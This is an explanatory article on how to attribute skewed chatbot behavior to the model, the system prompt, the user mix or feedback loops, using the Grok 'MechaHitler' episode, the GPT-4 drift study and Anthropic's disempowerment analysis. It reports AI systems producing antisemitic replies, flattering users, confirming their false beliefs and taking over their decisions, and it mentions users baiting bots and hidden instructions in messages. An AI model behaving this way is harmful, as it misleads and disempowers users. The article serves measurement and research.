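# Attributing an AI System's Behavioral Skew to the Model, Its Users or Feedback Loops

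## Where a skew in AI behavior can come from

The behavior of an AI system in public use can be skewed. For example, a chatbot may flatter its users, a news feed may favor one party, or a writing assistant may overuse a phrase. The skew can come from the trained model, the software and instructions a company adds to it, the people who use the system, or a feedback loop in which the system's outputs change those people or become training data. Attributing the skew to its source is hard because these causes act together, and an observer normally sees only their combined result.

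### The Grok posts of July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which replies on the social network X when someone types "@grok" in a post. On July 8, 2025, Grok produced a run of antisemitic replies, named Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and began calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in a 1992 video game. xAI switched off its text replies that afternoon. Over the next four days the company and its owner offered three explanations.

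Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

xAI's own account followed at the end of the week. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relates, the company traced the posts to an update of code upstream of the bot, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours. The update added a block of old, discarded instructions to the text that steered Grok's replies. xAI then ran ablations, which means taking out parts of a system and watching how the output changes, and singled out three lines. One encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct. Another asked it to reflect the tone and language of the post, and the last asked for engaging replies that read like a human's. Under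 these lines, xAI concluded, Grok went along with whatever stood earlier in a thread, hate speech included. In the full statement, which the page *Groks instructies* reproduces, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

On July 12 Musk gave another explanation, this time blaming the foundation model, the large network trained on bulk text from which a company builds its chatbot. In a post that Maginative (2025) quotes, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to find instructions that would avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

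Each explanation calls for a different repair. If a stray block of instructions did the damage, xAI can delete the block, as it did, and the fault lies with whoever released the update without catching it. If Grok gives in to anyone who pushes, the company has to train more resistance into it or filter its replies, and some of the blame moves to the people who pushed. Bad training text is the expensive case: the cure is a new model trained on other text, and responsibility reaches back to the people who chose the data, whatever the law then makes of it. The explanations can also combine. Musk himself joined two of them when he blamed, in a remark that PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* records, "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the bot. (A system prompt is the standing text of instructions that a developer puts in front of every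 conversation.)

xAI's account has the most evidence behind it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, written while the episode was still unfolding, noted that by all reports the Grok in X's private chat tab behaved normally while the public bot did not. xAI added that no other service running on a Grok model had the problem, and that after deleting the instructions it replayed the posts and threads that had set the bot off. Still, xAI was judging its own case, and "independent of the language model" can mean two things. That the update left the model untouched is easy to believe. That some other model would have praised Hitler under the same instructions is a much stronger claim, and ablations that vary the instructions while keeping the model cannot support it. Mowshowitz, who did not yet know about the stray block, discussed a line that xAI had openly added to Grok's prompt that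 weekend, about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. He was very confident that the same line would have done nothing of the kind to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### The possible sources

A *skew* is a measured departure of a system's behavior from a stated baseline, in a consistent direction. If the baseline is an even split between "he" and "she", a translation app has a skew when it uses "he" nine times out of ten to translate a sentence about a doctor from a language without gendered pronouns. The size of a skew depends on the baseline chosen. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) cites an image search from 2018 that returned few pictures of female chief executives, when women led only 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Such results show a large skew when compared with an even split, but may show none when compared with the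 actual population of chief executives.

The *model* is the trained weights alone, meaning the numbers set by training, without the surrounding software or instructions. If a new phone keyboard, working offline, completes "the nurse said that" with "she", the habit comes from its model. Developers train a chatbot's model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up the collection's habits of phrase and opinion. In post-training, developers give it examples of good answers, then have human raters, or a second model that imitates them, score answers it generates. Training uses this score, called a *reward signal*, to adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A skew can enter at either stage. For instance, if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training will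 strengthen agreement. The result is sycophancy, which experimenters can test for directly.

Recommenders, the systems that fill feeds, rank existing posts. For each user, the system collects candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to click, like, reply to or keep watching each one. It multiplies each prediction by a number that reflects how much the company values that reaction, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. A model makes the predictions, but the company chooses the multipliers as a business decision. A feed full of quarrels may therefore reflect an accurate prediction that people reply to quarrels, or a decision that one reply is worth ten likes.

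Those multipliers belong to the *serving layer*, which is everything between the weights and the user: the system prompt, any memory of earlier chats, retrieval (searching for documents and feeding them to the model), routing between models, and filters. If a shop's chatbot keeps recommending the house brand because the shop wrote that into the hidden system prompt, the serving layer is the source of the skew. According to xAI, it was also the source in Grok's case.

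The *user mix* is the share of each kind of user and request in the system's traffic. If younger pupils start using a homework helper every September, its answers get simpler then, even though the software hasn't changed.

An *interaction loop* occurs during use, when a system's outputs change what the user does next, which changes later outputs. For example, someone watches one video about a sore knee, gets five more, watches two of those, and soon has a feed about knees. A week after the July posts, users asked Grok 4, xAI's new model, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the MechaHitler replies, according to an xAI explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Grok's earlier outputs had led people to make the meme, which then shaped its later outputs through web search, without any retraining.

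In a *retraining loop*, a model's outputs, or people's reactions to them, become training data for the next version. For example, an email program suggests "Best regards", thousands of people accept the suggestion, and the next version learns from their mail that people like to write "Best regards". In June 2025, Musk proposed a much larger loop. He planned to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on. In one of the replies that Czopek collected, a user claimed that exposure to secondhand smoke is not real. If xAI had trained on such replies, the model would have picked up the lean of the people who answered Musk.

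### An accounting identity

Suppose an analyst sorts a system's traffic into kinds of user, indexed by *k*. Let *s<sub>k</sub>* be the share of requests that come from kind *k*, and *r<sub>k</sub>* the rate at which the system gives that kind the output in question: a flattering reply, say, or an extremist one. The overall rate *R* is then

$$R = \sum_k s_k \, r_k$$

This is arithmetic, so it holds however the users are sorted. It is useful because it separates two ways *R* can change. For example, a bot might get 1% of its requests from people trying to bait it into saying something vile. If they succeed 5% of the time and everyone else gets a vile reply once in 10,000 requests, the overall rate is about 6 in 10,000. If the baiters' share then grows to 10% and the bot stays the same, the rate rises to about 51 in 10,000. The rate rises by about the same amount if the baiters' share stays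 at 1% but an update to the bot raises their success rate to 50%. A headline saying that the bot has become nearly nine times worse would be accurate in both cases, but the bot itself changed only in the second.

People have misread real data in this way. Mehrabi and colleagues describe graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Within individual departments, women did as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Their overall rate was lower because they had applied more often to departments that admitted few people of either sex. The same survey describes an analysis of Reddit in which the average comment got shorter over the years, even though comments got longer within each group of users who had joined in the same year. The overall average fell because later arrivals wrote shorter comments and made up a growing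 share of the total.

So far the shares and the rates are fixed numbers. In a deployed system both have a history. Write *m<sub>t</sub>* for the model at time *t*, *l<sub>t</sub>* for the serving layer, *y<sub>t</sub>* for the outputs and *d<sub>t</sub>* for the logs collected up to then. With *s<sub>t</sub>* for the whole set of shares,

$$r_{k,t} = g_k(m_t, l_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, y_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = h(m_t, d_t)$$

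The rate of the behavior for each kind of user depends on the current model and serving layer. The next mix of users depends on the current mix and the current outputs, and the next model depends on the current model and the logs.

A causal diagram of this process has an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from the user to the request, and arrows run from the request, the serving layer and the model to the output. Another arrow runs from the output to the next day's users, because some people leave, some change their minds and some learn what gets a reaction. This arrow closes the interaction loop. The output also feeds into the logs and, through them, into the next model, which closes the retraining loop. Because every effect comes later than its cause, the diagram has no cycles once it is unrolled over time, and an analyst can in principle cut any arrow and ask what changes.

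A model's output can also lead the company to change the serving layer, as Grok's history shows. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Musk objected in June to an answer about right-wing violence and promised a fix, and that by July 6 Grok's instructions called for "politically incorrect" answers.

### Why logs alone cannot identify the cause

A hypothetical city newspaper has a chatbot that answers questions about a local election. Of its 1,000 logged replies, 650 favor party A and 350 favor party B, while the newspaper's baseline is an even split. One possibility is a biased model with neutral users, where supporters of each party ask half the questions and the model favors A 65% of the time whoever is asking. The other is a neutral model with biased users, where the model agrees with whoever is asking and supporters of A ask 650 of the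 questions. The identity gives 0.65 in both cases (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.65 and 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0), so the count of replies can't distinguish between them.

Logging more data helps, often a great deal. If the newspaper knew each user's party, it could compare the rates for the two groups and tell which explanation was right. But more logging leaves three gaps. First, the trait that matters may be missing from the log, since few people declare their party to a chatbot. Second, the trait may itself be an effect of the system, if last month's replies won supporters for A or drove supporters of B away. Third, a log contains only the replies of the system that was actually running, so if every request went through the same model and the same instructions, sorting users can't separate the model's effect from that of the instructions. Feeds have their own version of this last gap. Users can click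 only on what they see, as Mehrabi and colleagues point out, so the log has no clicks on posts that the ranking left out, even those people would have liked.

All of this happened with Grok. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million public posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok, dating from March to early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, 0.09% of the total, and three annotators read them all. Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. Usually the user had asked it to play a character, or had sworn at it and got the same tone back. Migliarini and colleagues attribute this to shallow safety training, and so to the model. But one of xAI's three faulty instructions was also to mirror the user's tone. The posts show that Grok mirrored people, but they can't show whether the habit came from its weights or from an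 instruction.

The collection also has few conversations from the 16 hours of the faulty update, which matter most. In July the researchers sampled about 150 conversations from each six-hour period, so those hours would have contributed roughly 400. Although the collection covers July 8, the classifier flagged no threats or identity attacks in it. X was deleting the worst posts at the time, and Migliarini and colleagues call their toxicity rate a lower bound. Screenshots, by contrast, overrepresent shocking replies, because people share the most shocking ones. Mowshowitz adds that a message to Grok can carry invisible instructions, so a screenshot may omit part of what the bot was answering.

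Comparing the days before and after July 7 does not solve the problem either, because too much changed in one week. xAI had edited the published prompt over the holiday weekend. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction of the episode, cites "decent evidence" that the company had also quietly switched the bot to a new model. The faulty update followed, and once the first screenshots spread, many people competed to see what they could make Grok write. Specialists also had trouble identifying the cause from the output. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, published before xAI explained itself, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who had worked at Twitter, judged a change in training a more likely cause than a system prompt. His guess was reasonable given what outsiders could see, but xAI's ablations were evidence against it.

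### Three counterfactual questions

Choosing between explanations that fit the log equally well requires a comparison that the log does not contain. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened if one cause had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Attribution involves asking three counterfactual questions.

It seems Grok would still have shown a skew with other users, though a weaker one. According to 80,000 Hours, the first strange replies came on Tuesday morning in Poland, hours before the American crowd gathered, when users who asked about politics got obscenities about a politician. Those users were not a random sample, though, and some may have been provoking the bot too. A proper test would send the system the same neutral requests on behalf of every user.

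Swapping the model or the serving layer can help show where a skew comes from, and the two swaps can give different results. xAI's ablations changed the serving layer, and the worst behavior went away. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters ran a similar test of Grok's politics in general, asking it 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right by the July 11 prompt, and a version of Grok sold to businesses without those prompts answered more neutrally. But Grok leaned left on abortion and discrimination under every prompt, which suggests that part of its politics comes from the weights. xAI does not mention the opposite swap in its statement, which would be to run a different model under the July 7 instructions. Outsiders could try this because the instructions are public, but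 the test would be rough without the threads and search results that Grok received.

One way to test whether a feedback loop is causing a skew is to cut the loop and see whether the skew remains. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok, which searched X for live material as it wrote its replies, may have found its own viral Hitler posts and taken them as a cue. That is a guess, since nobody outside xAI knows how the search worked that day, but it could be tested by replaying the same threads with live search switched off and seeing whether the replies improve. xAI cut a similar loop in the surname case by changing Grok's instructions so that it would no longer search the web when asked about its own identity. Cutting a retraining loop is harder because it means training the next model twice, once on data that include the old system's outputs and once on data without them. Few people outside the company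 that owns the model can do that.

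## Measuring the skew and splitting it with usage logs

An analyst has to check that a skew exists before explaining it. A count of flattering or hostile replies depends on the baseline, the unit counted and the conversations examined, and a mistake in any of these can produce a false trend. Once the count is sound, usage logs can show how much of a change in it coincided with a change in the users.

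### Was ChatGPT getting worse?

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had declined since its release in March, and a paper published that July seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI kept available to programmers, answered identical questions. Because the questions were the same, a change in the users could not explain any difference between the versions.

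The fall in programming performance looked dramatic. Chen and colleagues sent the model's answers to 50 easy LeetCode exercises to the site's automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the judge had never tested whether the June code was right. The June version had started to wrap its code in the marks that make a chat window display a passage as code, and the judge tried to run those marks as part of the program. When Chen and colleagues revised their paper in October, they stripped out the extra text and ran the test again. The March version still passed 52% of the problems, but the June version now passed 70%. That is a difference of only nine problems, so luck may account for some of the June version's lead. The June version had still ignored an instruction to give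 "the code only", which matters to anyone who feeds the answers into other software, but that is a different fault from programming badly.

A change in formatting could also look like an improvement. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required searching several Wikipedia articles. In one published example, the March version found the right answer, but the program around it required a different format and returned an error.

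The arithmetic test had a different flaw. In the first version of the paper, the model had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "composite". With only primes in the test, that switch looks like a collapse in accuracy. In October Chen and colleagues reported a balanced test of 500 primes and 500 composites, on which accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right on nearly every composite but only about 2% of the primes, and its score depended on the share of primes in the test. The makeup of a test set has the same role in the accounting identity as the user mix in live traffic.

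The balanced test did not settle how good the March version was at identifying primes. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that it only appeared to check for divisors, whereas Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the logic mostly sound. The two groups also tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes, with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the balanced test, the same as GPT-4 in March. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but it makes the score weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes.

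Other parts of the study are more reliable because Chen and colleagues measured how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, changed 27% of its answers between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, it changed 2.8% of its answers in one case and 7% in the other, so random variation doesn't explain most of the drift. They also counted changed answers separately from scores. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because corrected mistakes partly offset new ones.

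Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behavior, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. They found no evidence of lost capability but plenty of changed behavior. Skew concerns behavior, so changes like these would count as skew if the analyst describes them correctly. It was correct to say that GPT-4 adds formatting marks to code, but not that it had got worse at code. James Zou, one of the paper's three authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

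### What to count, and in which conversations

The natural baseline for a trend is the same system at an earlier date. The unit is less obvious, because an analyst can count replies, conversations or users, and the three can show different trends. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flattering enough to flag. A conversation with 10 replies then has about a 1% chance of containing a flagged one, and a conversation with 100 replies has nearly a 10% chance. If conversations get longer, the share that are flagged will rise even though the replies are no more flattering than before.

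Counting chats also gives heavy users more weight. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million chats and then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. More than a third of the original sample therefore came from people already included in it. A company should keep those extra chats if it wants to know how often its system flatters, but remove them if it wants to know how many people the system flatters.

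At this scale, another AI model does the counting by reading each chat and applying written criteria. The analyst should score old and new chats with the same classifier, since an updated one may be stricter or more lenient. Even then, a classifier can mistake a new style for new behavior, much as LeetCode's judge did, so people need to check its results on chats from the start and end of the period.

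### Mix, rate and interaction

A hypothetical chatbot has two kinds of chat, technical and personal, and a classifier flags sycophantic chats. The share of all chats it flags rises from 2.4% in the first month to 5.0% in the second.

| Kind of chat | Share, month 1 | Flagged, month 1 | Share, month 2 | Flagged, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 80% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Personal | 20% | 8% | 40% | 11% |
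| All | 100% | 2.4% | 100% | 5.0% |

Two things happened at once. Personal chats doubled their share, and the chatbot's flagged rate in them went up. To separate the two, change one at a time. If only the shares had changed, the overall rate would have been 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%, a rise of 1.4 points. This is the *mix effect*. If only the rates had changed, the overall rate would have been 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3.0%, a rise of 0.6 points, which is the *rate effect*. Together they make 2.0 points, but the actual rise was 2.6. The missing 0.6 is an *interaction*: the additional personal chats came in at the higher rate, and that part of the rise needed both changes. In the notation of the accounting identity, with a second subscript for the month,

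$$R_2 - R_1 = \sum_k (s_{k,2} - s_{k,1})\, r_{k,1} + \sum_k s_{k,1}\,(r_{k,2} - r_{k,1}) + \sum_k (s_{k,2} - s_{k,1})(r_{k,2} - r_{k,1})$$

where the three sums are the mix effect, the rate effect and the interaction.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published this method in 1955. Demographers wanted to know, for instance, how much of the difference between two places' death rates came from one having an older population. Kitagawa also gave a version with only two parts, which weights each change by the average of the two months instead of by the first. In the example, this version gives 1.7 points of mix and 0.9 of rate, because each part includes half of the interaction. An analyst who instead computes the mix effect at the second month's rates gets 2.0 points of mix and 0.6 of rate. Mix thus accounts for anything from 54% to 77% of the same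 rise, depending on which weights the analyst chooses, and the data don't determine which choice is right.

Iams and Thornton (1975), in *Decomposition of Differences*, used 1960 census data to show that ignoring the interaction can change the result. The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* recommends a method without interaction terms because the results are easier to interpret. Dividing the interaction fairly is a separate problem, and until an analyst has a reason to prefer one division, it is safer to report all three numbers.

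Economists use a related method named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published it in 1973 to study wage gaps. It fits a regression for each group, then splits the gap in average outcomes into a part due to the groups' different traits and a part due to the different coefficients on those traits. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) proves that this method and Kitagawa's give identical answers when the outcome is yes or no, the traits are categories and the regression is ordinary linear regression. For chat logs, the regression version is useful when a trait, such as conversation length, does not fall into neat categories. Kitagawa's version, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, needs only the shares and the rates, so a company could publish a table like the one above and outsiders could do the split without seeing anyone's chats.

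Mix effects can be large because rates differ widely between topics. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance chats, as quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of chats overall but in 38% of those about spirituality. If a tenth of the guidance chats moved from average topics to spirituality, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 12% even if the model stayed the same. A trait can also predict a behavior well without explaining any of its change over time. In an example from the Census Bureau's manual, race may strongly predict who is poor in any one year, while changes in the country's racial makeup explain little of the change in poverty between two years.

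### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group published *Who's in Charge?*, a much larger analysis of logs. They looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people with less control over their own beliefs and choices, and defined three ways this could happen. Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. It might make moral judgments for the user, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Or it might take over personal decisions and actions, for example by writing a user's romantic messages word for word. The team called this disempowerment *potential*, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does afterward.

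The data were 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as pure coding help, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three kinds of potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors": whether the user treated Claude as an authority, was attached to it, depended on it, or was in a vulnerable state.

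To validate the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The team also ran both models on 5,000 other conversations and found that Haiku's screening discarded about 12% of those Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. These are decent results for such a subjective task, but they are weak evidence for exact rates. Each scale has four levels, and a one-level difference can separate mild, which the team's main comparisons exclude, from moderate, which they include. The team also deliberately included many severe cases among the 50 conversations, so we can't learn much from them about false alarms in ordinary traffic, where severe cases are very rare. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as a severe distortion of reality, half of the reported cases would be errors. Sharma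 and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

In its summary, Anthropic puts severe potential for reality distortion at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion at 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion at 1 in 6,000. Moderate cases were more common, and the rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The figure was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. These rates are close to those in the worked example, so even a modest shift from coding to personal advice would raise Claude's overall rate.

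It is harder to tell whether Claude or the user started the distortion. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what a user already believed, using words like "CONFIRMED". In most of these cases, the user had asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and the claims grew as the conversation went on. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, because users also willingly let Claude judge for them.

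### A rise that mix could not explain

To see whether the problem was growing, the team needed older conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time but stores those that users rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to early November 2025, with about 43,000 from each full month. In the validation test, Haiku's screening let through about 22% of rated conversations, compared with 7% of ordinary traffic, so a trend among rated conversations may not be a trend in Claude's use as a whole.

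The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The six riskiest topics all made up a growing share of the ratings, while software's share fell. This shift explains only part of the increase, because the rates within those six topics also rose.

The team charted the shares and the rates but did not calculate how many points each contributed. One of their tables does suggest that the interaction was positive in the risky topics. It gives the correlation between each topic's monthly share of conversations and its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation is 0.92 for mental health and psychology and 0.83 for personal relationships, so in these topics the share and the rate rose together. For software it is −0.92. The team calculated the correlations to see whether people move to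 topics where Claude is more disempowering, but they caution that the correlations cannot show this. Any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will correlate, whatever the cause.

Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations for the rise in rates within topics, but say they cannot attribute the rise to any one of them.

The team concludes that new models alone cannot fully explain the rise. It sped up just after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but then continued for several months, whereas a worse model should raise the rate in a single step when it goes live. The conclusion is fair, but the argument has a gap. If users moved to the new models gradually, or took time to discover what they could get from them, the rate would climb gradually even if the models were the cause. A better reason to doubt that the models explain the rise is Anthropic's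 statement that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next, since sycophantic agreement is the main way Claude distorts reality.

The people giving ratings may have changed instead. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer users press thumbs down over botched simple tasks, so disempowering conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations. In the team's monthly figures, thumbs-down ratings fell from 27% of the total in December 2024 to 18% in April 2025, then only to 16% by October. Most of the decline therefore came before the sharp rise in June. Thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of complaints about botched tasks, but the timing of their decline doesn't seem to fit this explanation.

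Users may also have begun to tell Claude more. Of the four amplifying factors, vulnerability grew the most, and by November 2025 about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. The team doubts that people's lives had become so much harder in a year. More plausibly, users had grown comfortable confiding in Claude, or more of the people in distress had started giving ratings. Either would raise the rate within a topic without any change in the model. The explanations can also interact, since a warmer new model could attract lonelier users and lead existing ones to say more.

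### Why a rate effect is not yet a model effect

The problem with the Claude data is general. A rate effect is supposed to show that the system's behavior changed within a category, but a category contains many different people and requests. In the worked example, suppose personal chats come in two kinds, everyday advice and crises. In both months the classifier flags 5% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Crises make up a fifth of personal chats in month 1 and two-fifths in month 2. The flagged rate for personal chats then rises from 8% to 11%, just as in the table, but the chatbot treats each kind of user as it did before. An analyst with two categories would report a rate effect of 0.6 points and an interaction of 0.6, while an analyst with three would attribute the entire 2.6-point rise to mix.

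Finer categories can also move the answer in the other direction. If a chatbot gets worse with people in crisis while fewer of them use it, the rate for personal chats may stay flat, and only a finer split will reveal the problem. An earlier version of Oaxaca and Sierminska's paper (2023) quotes a warning from Kitagawa on this point. Adding variables to a regression explains more and more of the variation, but adding categories doesn't necessarily explain more of a difference between two rates, and the mix effect need not settle at any level of detail.

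Some categories are also unsafe to use. Sharma and colleagues could have sorted conversations by the user's vulnerability, and the rate effect would probably have shrunk. But they know about vulnerability only from what users tell Claude. If a more sympathetic model leads more users to disclose it, sorting by disclosure counts part of the model's effect as a change in the users. Sorting by traits fixed before the conversation, such as account creation date, avoids this. Even a pure mix effect does not rule out the model as a cause, because the model may have attracted the new users.

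A rate effect can also include the effect of a change to the serving layer. Sorting the logs by settings can help identify it. For example, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of its selectable personalities.

### Do users reward it?

The same ratings are also relevant to a possible retraining loop. If users like disempowering replies and Anthropic trains on their reactions, each new model might produce more of them. Users seemed to like these replies, since conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average of about 80%. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics. Where users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, approval fell below the average. Part of that drop comes from how the cases were identified, because the classifier relied partly on users' expressions of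 regret. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings.

A rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs up may be for Claude's warmth or useful information rather than its flattery. The data also don't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues separately tested the next step in the feedback loop, the *preference model*, which stands in for human raters and supplies the reward signal. They had Claude write 360 conversations that each ended with an invitation to overstep, such as a tired user asking it to "just decide for me". Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The team then took *N* of the replies, kept the one that the preference model scored highest and checked whether it was disempowering. The larger *N* is, the more the preference model's scores determine which reply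 is kept.

With a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, the share of disempowering replies barely changed as *N* grew. So this reward signal pushed Claude neither toward disempowerment, as the thumbs-up data might suggest, nor away from it. In individual cases, the disempowering reply did score higher. A reply that ordered the tired user to stop work and eat scored 0.84, while one that gave much the same advice but left the choice to the user scored −0.14. Many people would call the first reply kind, and the team admits that its judge sometimes separated replies with no apparent difference between them. The result weakens the case for a feedback loop, but only for one preference model and a set of artificial prompts. It cannot show which signals shaped the models Anthropic released in May 2025.

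### What would have separated the explanations

In December 2025, Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of Claude conversations, Haiku 4.5 about 22% and Opus 4.5 about 13%. Comparing these models' rates in the same week and on the same topic would supply some of the missing evidence, because it would remove the effect of anything that changed over time for everyone. Users partly choose their model, so the fairest comparison would follow people who used two of them. Following the same raters from spring to autumn would also show whether individuals had changed or new people had arrived.

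A random sample of unrated conversations from every month would have removed the doubts about who gives ratings. Anthropic does not keep such conversations long enough, but splitting the skew requires only shares and rates. If a company runs its classifier every month and saves a small table of these for each topic and model, it can delete the conversations and still analyze the trend years later. However, it needs the classifier from the start, and it must run the old version alongside any new one for long enough to compare them.

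The most direct approach is to give a new model the words of earlier users. For its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, had newer models continue them and graded the new replies. In relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Since the user's side of the conversation was the same for every model, a shift in users cannot account for a difference between them. When an analyst selects conversations because the old model failed in them, some of those failures happened by chance, so the old model would also do better on a second try. The old model therefore has to answer the same conversations again, alongside the new one.

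## Testing a chatbot with the user or the system held fixed

Usage logs show one system answering the people who happened to use it. In an experiment, a tester can choose both. One option is to send identical requests to a system before and after changing a single component, such as the weights, the system prompt, the memory or the retrieval. The other option is to leave the system alone and change what the user says, or what the system knows about the user. In the notation of the accounting identity, where the rate for users of kind *k* is $r_k = g_k(m, l)$, the two comparisons estimate

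$$g_k(m', l) - g_k(m, l) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_j(m, l) - g_k(m, l)$$

Here *m′* is a different model, and *j* and *k* are two kinds of user. Replacing *l* with *l′* tests the serving layer in the same way.

### Why single transcripts mislead

A chatbot chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random using probabilities that its model computes, so an unchanged system can give the same prompt a flattering reply one time and a blunt one the next. Suppose an old version flatters in 30% of its replies to some prompt and a new version in 60%. A tester who takes one reply from each will see no difference 46% of the time, and will see only the old version flatter 12% of the time. With 100 replies from each, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more data. For a gap between 35% and 40% to be just twice its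 standard error, a tester needs about 750 replies from each version.

A thousand replies to one prompt show only how the chatbot responds to that prompt. A good test uses many prompts, draws several replies to each, and calculates uncertainty across prompts or people instead of treating every reply as independent.

Testers sometimes try to remove the randomness by setting the *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. Even at zero, results can still vary between runs. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited recorded conversations to see how the final answer would change. They took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more at temperature zero. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs.

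### Swapping one component

The simplest test keeps the user's messages fixed and changes the model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 study of chatbot advice, reports many models' replies to the same 60 opening messages, which covered 30 tasks with two user leanings each. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each reply for agreement and flattery, and the ratings showed no substantial trend toward more sycophancy over time. This gives a little more reason to doubt that newer models caused the rise in disempowerment potential among rated Claude conversations. But the test covers only first replies, and the worst of those conversations built up over many turns.

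Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested four versions of a chatbot with the same users. They invited back 530 participants who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier, and had them talk to the versions side by side without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. The team trained two others further on the old ratings, one on everyone's ratings pooled together and one on each person's own. The fourth had a description of the person in its system prompt. Further training made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants preferred them. Participants liked the model trained on their own ratings only slightly more than the one trained on the pooled ratings. After the first message, people said different things to each version, so only the opening replies can be strictly compared.

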